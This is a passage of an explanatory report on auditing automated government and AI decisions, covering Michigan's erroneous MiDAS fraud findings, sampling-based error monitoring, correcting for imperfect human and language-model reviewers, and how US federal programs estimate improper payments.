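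### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, accused claimants of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and wages reported by employers, then sent questionnaires. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a claimant who did not reply within 10 or 14 days received a finding of intentional fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not determine intent. It charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 for overpaid benefits and $28,380 in penalties, although her notice listed a total of $34,475, which is $1,000 less than the sum of those charges.

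The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. Overall, about 70% were wrong. Claimants had appealed another 4,955 findings. Even if all of those were right, about 65% of all the findings were wrong.

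The 93% error rate often given in news reports comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases (FOX 17, 2016). That is fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the system flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Dale (2023), the agency's director, still cited 93% six years after the full review had produced the lower figure.

"Wrong" here refers to the finding of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. An audit that checked only for overpayments would have reported a much lower error rate.

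A small random sample could have exposed the problem. Suppose an auditor had drawn five of the computer's findings at random and decided in advance to raise an alarm if at least three were wrong. The chance of an alarm would have been 97% at an error rate of 85%, compared with about 0.1% at an error rate of 5%. At the 85% rate, a sample of 20 would have had a 93% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that more than half of the findings were wrong. The computer made about 60 findings a day, so either sample could have revealed the problem on the first day if the error rate was already that high.

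Reviewers would have needed a better standard than the rules MiDAS used. Staff who decided cases by hand could use the same rules, and a reviewer who applied them would have agreed with most of the program's mistakes. One rule averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked in weeks when they had not. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's early update on cases with staff involvement, reports this averaging in 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A useful audit in 2013 would have had to question the averaging and ask claimants and employers what had happened.

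A control chart based on the system's own record could also have missed the problem. If 85% of findings were wrong from the start, the chart would have shown a steady 85% error rate and raised no alarm. Control charts detect change, so an auditor also needs a fixed limit on the acceptable error rate. Under Dodge's plan, by contrast, reviewers applying a sound standard would never have found 100 correct findings in a row, so they would not have moved on to sampling.

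According to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the director switched off automated fraud findings around August 2015 after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The system had been running for about 22 months.

### What an alarm should trigger

An agency should decide how it will respond to an alarm before the first one occurs. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected views from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant complained that it was unclear what organizations planned to do after detecting an anomaly.

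Because there is a false alarm every 70 days, the first response to an alarm should take little time. The team can draw a fresh sample of 500 decisions, which takes two days if it stops its other reviews. The sample will contain 2.5 errors on average if the rate is still 0.5%, and ten if it has risen to 2%. The auditor should exclude the sample that set off the alarm from this estimate, because it was singled out for having many errors and would bias the estimate upward.

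Meanwhile, the agency can hold the decisions for which delay does the least harm. Pausing fraud penalties for two days does little harm, but people may be left without rent money if their benefit payments are paused. It is harder to decide whether to pause a system that refuses medical care, since a patient may need an answer the same day. People can then decide the urgent cases.

If the fresh sample confirms the fault and it began with an update, the agency can roll back to the previous version. Rolling back doesn't help when the cause is a new kind of applicant, and after a change in the law the old version would apply the wrong rules.

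Neither step corrects past mistakes. In our example, the system makes about 3.1 million decisions before the alarm, and the team would need 34 years to review them all. If the agency has fixed the fault, it can run the corrected program on the stored cases and review only those whose answers change. Even 46,000 changed answers would take the team about six months, so the agency may have to reverse some kinds of error automatically.

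Michigan could review every case because it had far fewer of them. Under a court settlement, it suspended collections and reviewed past findings. The review ended in August 2017, two years after the shutdown, and led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. A team checking 250 cases a day would have needed about 250 working days, but many claimants had already lost tax refunds or wages.

### When to set a new baseline

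Participants in NIST's workshops also called for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review. An inaccurate baseline can make a chart nearly useless. If an auditor finds five errors in 1,000 reviews, the estimated rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.2%. At a true rate of 0.8%, the chart with 100 reviews and a limit of three would give a false alarm every three weeks.

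The auditor needs a fresh baseline after any change that could alter many decisions, such as a new model version, a new legal rule or a redesigned application form. This is difficult when the agency buys its software, and one workshop participant said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. The agency can require vendors to announce changes and record the version used for each decision.

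Resetting the chart's baseline after every release can hide a rise in the error rate. If an update raises the rate from 0.5% to 2%, the new baseline will make 2% look normal. The auditor should therefore compare each new version's error rate with the old version's before accepting a new baseline.

The cheapest way is to run both versions on the same cases and review a random sample of those on which they disagree. Where two versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases cannot affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose the versions disagree on 2% of yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers check 200 of these disagreements. If the new version is wrong in 60% of them and the old one in 40%, the new version's error rate is higher by

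2% × (60% − 40%) = 0.4 percentage points

with a standard error of 0.14 points. If the old version's error rate is 1% and the new one's is 1.4%, separate random samples would need about 12,000 reviews of each version for the same precision. The comparison doesn't reveal either version's overall error rate, so the new baseline still requires an ordinary random sample.

### How far human review can keep up

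Rao and colleagues report concerns that people cannot keep pace with AI systems as use grows, that human review is expensive, and that qualified staff are hard to find. They do not test solutions to these problems.

With random sampling, the number of reviews does not have to grow with the number of decisions to detect a change equally quickly. At ten million decisions a day, the p-chart with 100 reviews would still detect a jump to 2% in 3.1 days. However, about 460,000 extra wrong decisions would accumulate by then, so an agency that wants to hold that number constant needs more reviews as the system grows.

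Sampling doesn't help when correct labels arrive late or not at all. According to research cited in the NIST report, correct labels for live decisions are often late, costly or unavailable. If reviewers must wait 30 days for an employer to confirm someone's wages, a jump in the error rate to 2% adds 450,000 wrong decisions before the first useful result arrives. Automated checks of the incoming data can detect a change in the applicants sooner, but they don't show whether the decisions are wrong.

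In our example, frequent small samples detect a jump in the error rate sooner than occasional large ones. A team could review 700 decisions at the end of each week and raise an alarm at nine errors, which gives a false alarm about every two years. If the error rate jumped to 2% at the start of a week, the alarm would come after about 7.5 days on average. The CUSUM chart uses the same 700 reviews a week and has a similar false alarm rate, but its average delay is 4.5 days.

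## When the reviewers are also wrong

The usual margin of error assumes that reviewers judge every sampled case correctly, but reviewers miss some wrong decisions and mark some right ones as wrong. When errors are rare, these false alarms can distort the estimate more than the misses.

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions they mark wrong, and their specificity is the share of right decisions they mark right. Suppose a system's true error rate is 0.5%, and its reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Among 10,000 decisions, 50 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 40 of them. The other 9,950 are right, but the reviewers mark 1% of those wrong too, which adds about 100. The estimated error rate is therefore about 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

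In general, with a true error rate p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the apparent error rate is

a = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The misses and false alarms cancel out when the true error rate p equals (1 − Sp)/((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)), which is 4.8% for these reviewers. The audit overstates the error rate when p is below that threshold and understates it when p is above. At a true rate of 20%, it would report 16.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for language models that grade other models' answers.

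Such reviewers would make a strict acceptance plan useless. The 300-case plan would reject even an error-free batch 95% of the time, since the chance of 300 reviews without a false alarm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a sample does come back clean, the upper bound of 0.99% applies only to the apparent error rate. Because reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the bound on the true rate is higher, at 0.99%/0.8, or 1.24%.

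### Correcting the apparent rate

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01395 − 0.01)/0.79 = 0.005, which recovers the true rate of 0.5%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the auditor assumes 98.5% instead of 99%, the estimate becomes (0.01395 − 0.015)/0.785, or −0.13%. Reviewers with that specificity would mark 1.5% of decisions wrong even if the system never erred, which is more than the audit found. A specificity of 99.5% would give an estimate of 1.13%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% changes the estimate only to 0.57% or 0.44%.

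Negative estimates occur in practice. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an AI judge to check whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalog. For films, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three human-labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That avoids an impossible figure, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that there are no errors.

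### How well the auditor knows the reviewers

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the auditor needs calibration cases, whose correct answers come from a more reliable source, such as senior specialists who contact the claimants. With n audited decisions, m₀ calibration cases that are right and m₁ that are wrong, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

SE = √( a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

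Suppose the team audits 1,000 decisions and has 500 calibration cases, 400 in which the decision was right and 100 in which it was wrong. If the team treats the reviewers' error rates as exactly known, the margin of error is 0.92 percentage points. Including the uncertainty in those rates raises it to 1.54 points. Even if the team audited an unlimited number of decisions, the margin would only fall to 1.23 points. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 9,700 calibration cases in which the decision was right, even with unlimited auditing.

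The formula also gives the best mix of calibration cases to collect, which is about 50 right decisions for every wrong one at an error rate of 0.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the results to choose the mix. They also adjust the formula for small samples.

A bootstrap can also account for this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used an AI classifier that had recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs of items and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers in the sample and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

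Some auditors slip known errors into the reviewers' queue to see how many they catch. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that readers may unconsciously change their threshold when a queue contains more positive cases than usual. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

The correction assumes that reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity in the audit as in the calibration cases. This assumption is especially problematic when an agency compares two versions of a system. Suppose both versions have a 5% error rate, but the new one writes more persuasive explanations, so reviewers catch 60% of its errors instead of 80%. The audit reports about 4.9% for the old version and 3.9% for the new one. Correcting both with the old sensitivity gives 5.0% and 3.7%, which makes the false improvement larger.

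In a real case with biology questions, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing one calibration between two language models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The danger grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 approaches zero, because the correction divides by it. In Crayton (2026), *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, an automatic scorer looked accurate overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting a model. The difference between two of these was 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but 2.3 according to a separate language model used as the reference.

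### When the rules allow more than one answer

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the rules are incomplete, not because one of them made a mistake. Suppose a claimant's brother gives her $300 every month, and the rules do not say whether such help counts as income. Two careful reviewers may reach different answers, and more training will not show which one is right.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three reasons why human ratings differ: lapses of attention, differences of interpretation, and forms that force a rater to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. They propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. In a comparison of five commercial language models on recognizing toxic comments, the model chosen using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen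 using their approach.

An auditor can use the same idea to report a range. If 5 of 1,000 decisions are wrong under every reasonable reading of the rule and another 12 are wrong under only some, the observed error rate is between 0.5% and 1.7%. A larger sample would not close this gap, but the agency could close it by clarifying the rule. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help with these 12 cases because it assumes that each decision is either right or wrong.

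### Agreement and double review

Auditors often report how often two reviewers agree, but high agreement is easy to get when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each mark a random 1% of cases wrong will agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is zero for the random reviewers and 1 for perfect agreement.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from a study of an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently checked 80 conversations for defects, without seeing any automated verdicts. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was 0.61. One person flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

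Low agreement can reveal an unclear question. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, measured agreement among three reviewers with a version of kappa, using synthetic data on 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.65 for one question and only 0.09 for another. High agreement does not prove accuracy, however, because reviewers who all applied Michigan's wage-averaging rule could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong.

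Double review can greatly reduce mistakes if reviewers make them independently. Suppose two reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% judge each case, and a third with the same accuracy settles disagreements. The combined sensitivity rises to about 90% and the specificity to 99.97%. At a true error rate of 0.5%, the audit's expected estimate is then 0.48%. Only about 2% of cases need the third reviewer, so the audit takes slightly more than twice as many reviews as single review would.

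The third reviewer never sees a case that the first two get wrong in the same way. If half of the false alarms come from a misunderstanding that all three reviewers share, the audit's estimate will be about 0.95%, nearly twice the true rate.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women for more tests and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who did not know the first readers' verdicts, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The first readers had missed about 12% of the cancers found by either reader, and 530 of the extra recalls were false alarms.

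### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Sometimes there is no better source for the right answers than the reviewers themselves. A latent-class model can then treat the truth as unobserved and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. As *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* explains, the classic version needs two tests and two populations. For an audit, these could be two reviewers and two counties.

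Each county's results fall into four groups, depending on which reviewers marked the decision wrong. The four shares add up to 100%, so each county gives three independent numbers, and the two counties together give six. There are also six unknowns, because each reviewer has a sensitivity and a specificity and each county has an error rate. With only one county, the auditor would have three numbers, which is too few to solve for the five unknowns.

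The method requires the two counties to have different error rates and each reviewer to be as accurate in one county as in the other. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the truth about a case, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's more or less likely. That is often implausible, because a confusing file is likely to mislead both reviewers. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ignoring such dependence can bias the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. If the mistakes tend to coincide, the model overestimates sensitivity and specificity, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*.

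In the 80 coffee-shop conversations, the first person caught 8 of the 9 defects the second person found, or 89%. If all the flags were correct and the two people's misses were independent, dividing the first person's 15 defects by 0.89 gives an estimated total of about 17. But if some defects are hard for anyone to see, both people will have missed them, and the true total is higher.

Some statistical models allow for dependence between reviewers' errors, but *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones as difficult to implement. No such model can detect a mistake that every reviewer always makes, because the data would look the same if the reviewers were right.

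### Reviewers who see the machine's decision

Reviewers usually see the decision they are checking, and it can influence their own judgment. This is called anchoring, or automation bias when the decision comes from a machine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

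An equally strong effect could make an audit nearly useless. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and seeing the decision lowers reviewers' sensitivity from 80% to 20% while raising their specificity from 99% to 99.9%. The audit's estimated error rate would then be 1.10% instead of 4.95%.

Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

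The design of the review form can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures from company reports. They randomly varied whether people had to supply a correction when they rejected a suggestion, whether the first three suggestions were right, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Requiring corrections made people accept more wrong suggestions, and bonuses had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. An audit form that requires an explanation only for decisions marked wrong may therefore discourage reviewers from finding errors, even without pressure from their employer.

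In blind review, the reviewer does not see the earlier decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader recommended a recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that recommendation and 69.8% when they could not. If the first reader did not recommend a recall, blinding made almost no difference.

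The comparison was not randomized, and first readers also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded, so the screening centers probably differed in other ways. The paper also cites a Dutch study without arbitration, in which blind double reading detected 83% of cancers and non-blind reading detected 76%. These effects are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but they concern the influence of colleagues rather than AI.

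For an automated benefits decision, a reviewer could decide the claim from the application and evidence before seeing the system's answer. This takes longer than checking a finished decision, and it can produce false alarms when the rules leave room for judgment. The reviewer therefore needs to say afterward whether the system's answer was also acceptable, and the auditor should keep both answers. To measure anchoring directly, the auditor can hide the system's decision in a random half of the cases and compare how many errors reviewers find in each half.

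### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review every decision, which eliminates sampling error but not the model's mistakes. Two production studies from 2026 show opposite failures.

Zhang and colleagues compared automated checks of the coffee-ordering agent with thorough human review. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, they flagged none, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across all batches, the checks caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

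The language model's notes described many of these problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, but the scoring form had no category for either, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail check did not use the model's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Much of the low sensitivity therefore came from the design of the form and the software around the model.

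The Rogan–Gladen correction does not help when the reported rate is zero. With a = 0, the numerator is Sp − 1, which is at most zero, so the estimate cannot be positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nothing can be inferred about the true rate from a zero without separate human data. If human review had shown that the check caught 20% of bad conversations, zero flags in 100 would still give an upper bound of about 3%/0.2, or 15%. But the check caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, in which case there is no useful upper bound.

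When the reported rate is above zero, the correction can be large. With a sensitivity of 20%, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50% if specificity is perfect and 33% if it is 95%. Zhang and colleagues treat such figures only as illustrations, because they did not measure specificity and they calculated sensitivity over recurring problems rather than conversations. Their test also included a higher share of difficult conversations than real customers would produce.

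*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had too many false alarms. A second language model reexamined 140,000 failures that the company's AI judges had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to a judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become worse. A control chart based on that judge would have raised a false alarm.

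The company changed some of the judges and told many of them to fail only clear or pervasive problems. For most kinds of failure, it also ran the judge up to five times and raised a flag only if every run agreed. On a test set of 2,482 cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The new system also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set, but the researchers had designed these failures to be unmistakable. For the judge with only 12 such cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity extends down to 73.5%.

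These changes help analysts find problems worth fixing, but they make the judges less suitable for estimating an error rate. A judge that ignores borderline failures applies a narrower definition of error, so the reported rate would fall even if the products stayed the same.

### Valid estimates from an imperfect judge

If a language model has judged every decision and experts have judged a random sample, an auditor can use prediction-powered inference instead of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. A tuned version gives the model's verdicts less weight when the model is a poor judge.

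The table applies their formulas to a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The judge reviews an unlimited stream of decisions, and experts review 5,000 random decisions. The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Method | True error rate 0.5% | True error rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers alone | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.29 | 0.60 |
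| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Using the judge nearly halves the margin of error when errors are common. But when errors are rare, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the judge.

Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the expert-reviewed cases are not a random sample of the stream. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), calibrating the judge's detailed scores gave intervals nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. But when the share of correct answers differed between the calibration and test cases, the calibrated estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. This advantage depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same.

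*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range when there are few expert answers. This accepts some bias in exchange for less random variation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when cases were also divided into strata.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to testing a claim, such as that the error rate is below 1%. The method first converts this limit into the rate the judge would report if the true error rate were 1%, which is 1.79% in the example. It then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With the 5,000 expert-reviewed cases, the resulting cutoff is about 1.53%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the judge's reported rate is about 1.40%, and the test confirms the claim about 80% of the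 time, compared with about 99% for an exact test using only the experts' answers.

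## How US federal programs estimate improper payments

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell whether a payment was right because the file lacks a pay stub or a doctor's note. Under US federal law, such a payment counts as an error. This rule and several others like it have a large effect on the error rates the government publishes.

### Improper, unknown and technically improper payments

The *Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019*, enacted in 2020, defines an improper payment as one that an agency made in the wrong amount, whether too high or too low, or should not have made at all. If an agency cannot tell whether a payment was proper because documents are missing or inadequate, it must count the payment as improper in its estimate.

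The White House budget office sorts payments into finer categories in its guidance (OMB, 2021), which it has kept in effect (OMB, 2026). The table applies these categories to five made-up benefit payments of $500 each.

| What the reviewer finds | Category | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| The right amount was $400 | Overpayment | $100 |
| The right amount was $600 | Underpayment | $100 |
| $500 was right, but the agency skipped a step that a statute or regulation requires | Technically improper | $500 |
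| The file has no income records, so the right amount is unclear | Unknown | $500 |
| $500 was right, but the agency skipped a step that only its own handbook requires | Proper | $0 |

The agency would report $1,200 of its $2,500 as improper or unknown, a rate of 48%. Reviewers established only $100 in overpayments and $100 in underpayments.

As the example shows, the improper payment rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reported a 2025 improper payment rate of 4.00% for Medicare's drug plans and a net rate of 3.01%. These figures imply overpayments of about 3.5% and underpayments of about 0.5%.

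The guidance also caps the error in any payment at the amount of the payment. If an agency paid $100 but owed $1,000, at most $100 of the $900 shortfall can count. Wrongful refusals to pay do not count.

None of these categories measures fraud. OMB lets an agency classify an overpayment as fraud only after a court or similar body has ruled on it, and the samples do not have to be designed to measure fraud. Reviewers may also miss fraud, for example by approving a claim backed by forged documents. Many improper payments involve only an honest mistake or a lost form, but software at Michigan's unemployment agency treated overpaid claimants as fraudsters.

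CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise warns that its rates do not measure fraud. According to GAO, estimating fraud separately for individual programs is hard because agencies' data on known fraud are incomplete and inconsistent.

### When an agency has to estimate

At least once every three years, agencies must assess every program that spends more than $10 million a year. They can rely on judgment alone, considering factors such as the program's complexity and staff training. If improper and unknown payments together probably exceed a legal threshold, the agency must publish an estimate the following year.

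A program crosses the threshold if these payments exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending, or if they exceed $100 million. For a program that spends $400 million, the threshold is $10 million, or 2.5% of spending. For one that spends $2 billion, it is $30 million, or 1.5%. For one that spends $20 billion, it is $100 million, or 0.5%.

OMB considers a sampling plan statistically valid if it produces a point estimate with a confidence interval. OMB's guidance sets no maximum width for the interval, but an agency that cannot produce one has to explain why. Each agency chooses the confidence level with its statistician, and an agency official certifies the plan. OMB receives the plan but does not formally approve it.

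The lack of a precision standard matters because the Act also requires each reported rate to be below 10%. Suppose a program's true rate is 12%. If its estimate has a standard error of two percentage points, the program has about a 16% chance of reporting a rate below 10%. With a standard error of half a point, this would almost never happen. A program with a high error rate therefore has a better chance of passing if its sample is small. An acceptance plan would limit that chance in advance.

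Even so, nine of the 14 agencies to which the 10% limit applied had at least one program above it in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's April 2026 report *Improper Payments*.

### Four sampling designs

Four large programs show how much designs can differ within these rules. Traditional Medicare, which pays providers for each service, uses Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT). Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, uses Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM). Unemployment insurance uses Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM), the national audit of weekly payments and denials. The estimate for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the incomes of low-paid workers, comes from the tax authority's random research audits.

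| | CERT | PERM | BAM (paid claims) | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A claim | A payment or an eligibility decision | One week's payment | A tax return |
| Sample | Stratified by type of claim | 17 states a year, in rotation | 360 or 480 payments per state a year | Part of a stratified sample of about 15,000 returns a year |
| Reviewer | Federal contractor | Federal contractors | State investigators | Tax examiners |
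| Rate for 2025 | 6.55% | 6.1% | 14.9% | 32.7% |
| Margin of error, in points | About 0.65 | Under 1.0 | 3 to 4 for one state | Under 5.4 |
| Age of the data | One to two years | Up to several years | Months | Several years |

CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives CERT's 95% confidence interval for the 2025 improper payment rate as 5.9% to 7.2%, or about $26 billion to $32 billion of the $440 billion spent. If all claims were for equal amounts, a simple random sample of about 5,600 would give the same precision. CERT reviews tens of thousands because claims range from cheap blood tests to long hospital stays, and because it also needs estimates for different types of care.

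The margins for PERM and the tax credit are upper limits inferred from the increases GAO lists as substantial, which are 1.0 percentage points for Medicaid and 5.4 for the tax credit. GAO calls a change substantial only if it exceeds the rate's reported margin of error. The BAM figures treat each state's sample as a simple random sample of equal payments.

BAM's sample sizes suit state estimates better than a national estimate. If all states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico meet their quotas, the national sample has nearly 24,000 payments. A state that makes 15% of all payments would get only 2% of the reviews, so its sampling error would strongly affect the national rate. Proportional allocation would give a more precise national rate, but small states would then have too few cases to learn much about their own errors.

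PERM's national rate is slow to reflect changes in states' error rates. CMS divides the states and the District of Columbia into three groups of 17, and reviewers measure one group each year (*2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data*, 2026). The national rate combines the latest results from all three. If the groups spend equal amounts and every state's rate falls from 9% to 6% at once, the national rate will be 8% in the first year, 7% in the second and 6% in the third.

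The 17 states measured for 2025 did not include California, Texas, Florida or New York, the four most populous. Medicaid's national rate rose by one percentage point that year. If those 17 states account for about a third of spending, their combined rate must have risen by about three points since they were last measured.

CERT measures the whole country every year, but its results are also late. The estimate for fiscal year 2025 covers claims that providers submitted from July 2023 to June 2024. When CMS published its fact sheet in January 2026, the newest of these claims were about 18 months old. An estimate this old can show long-term trends, such as the fall in CERT's rate from 12.09% in 2015, but a control chart would be far better for detecting a faulty software update.

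Reviewers in the four programs also have different evidence. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, reviewers check claims against Medicare's coverage, coding and payment rules. A CMS manual reproduced by AAPC, an association of medical coders, states that CERT tells Medicare's payment contractor which claims it has sampled only after the contractor has processed them. This keeps the contractor from handling sampled claims with special care. A second contractor then asks the provider for medical records and reviews them.

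Providers can falsify the records they send, and even honest providers may fail to send any. BAM investigators can get evidence from outside the original file by contacting claimants and employers. Tax examiners often have to find out where a child lived during the year. OMB's guidance gives time spent with a guardian as an example of information that no database contains, so an automated check could not settle this either.

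### The totals for 2025

GAO put improper payments for fiscal year 2025 at about $186 billion, across 64 programs at 15 agencies. Overpayments accounted for $153.1 billion, unknown payments for $14.3 billion, underpayments for $10.0 billion and technically improper payments for $8.4 billion. The table lists the eight programs with estimates of at least $5 billion. Each rate is a share of the program's spending, not of its cases.

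| Program | Improper payments, in billions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | $37.4 | 6.1% |
| Medicare fee-for-service | $28.8 | 6.6% |
| Medicare Advantage | $23.7 | 6.1% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $21.1 | 32.7% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | $10.2 | 10.9% |
| Shuttered Venue Operators Grant | $10.1 | 68.9% |
| Supplemental Security Income | $7.3 | 11.6% |
| Unemployment insurance | $5.6 | 14.9% |

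Including its drug plans, Medicare accounts for $57 billion, or 31% of the total. (One of GAO's charts gives its share as 20%, which does not match the dollar figures.)

The programs rank differently by amount of improper payments than by rate. Medicaid has the largest amount but one of the lowest rates in the table. The Shuttered Venue program, which gave pandemic grants to theaters and similar businesses, has a rate eleven times Medicaid's but about a quarter of the amount.

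GAO's test for a substantial change is also less strict than it looks. When two independent estimates have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the difference between them is

√( m₁² + m₂² )

For CERT, the margins of error were about 0.45 points in 2024 and 0.65 in 2025, so the margin for the difference is 0.79. The rate fell by 1.11 points, more than chance would usually produce. But if a program has the same margin in both years and its true rate doesn't change, its estimate will move by more than that margin about one time in six. To list a change, GAO also requires it to be at least $1 billion, and acknowledges that sampling variation may explain part of the changes it lists.

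### How definitions and methods change the total

The Becker's article *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* reports that insufficient documentation caused more than 77% of Medicaid's improper payments, or about $29 billion. Medicaid's rate would be about 1.4% if all of those payments were correct, and the published 6.1% if none were. Better records would narrow this range, but a larger sample would not.

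At least $6 billion of Medicaid's undocumented payments must be classed as overpayments or underpayments in GAO's breakdown, because the "unknown" and "technically improper" categories total only $22.7 billion across all federal programs. They are almost certainly counted as overpayments, since a missing document is rarely evidence that someone received too little. The $153 billion in overpayments therefore includes some undocumented payments that may have been correct.

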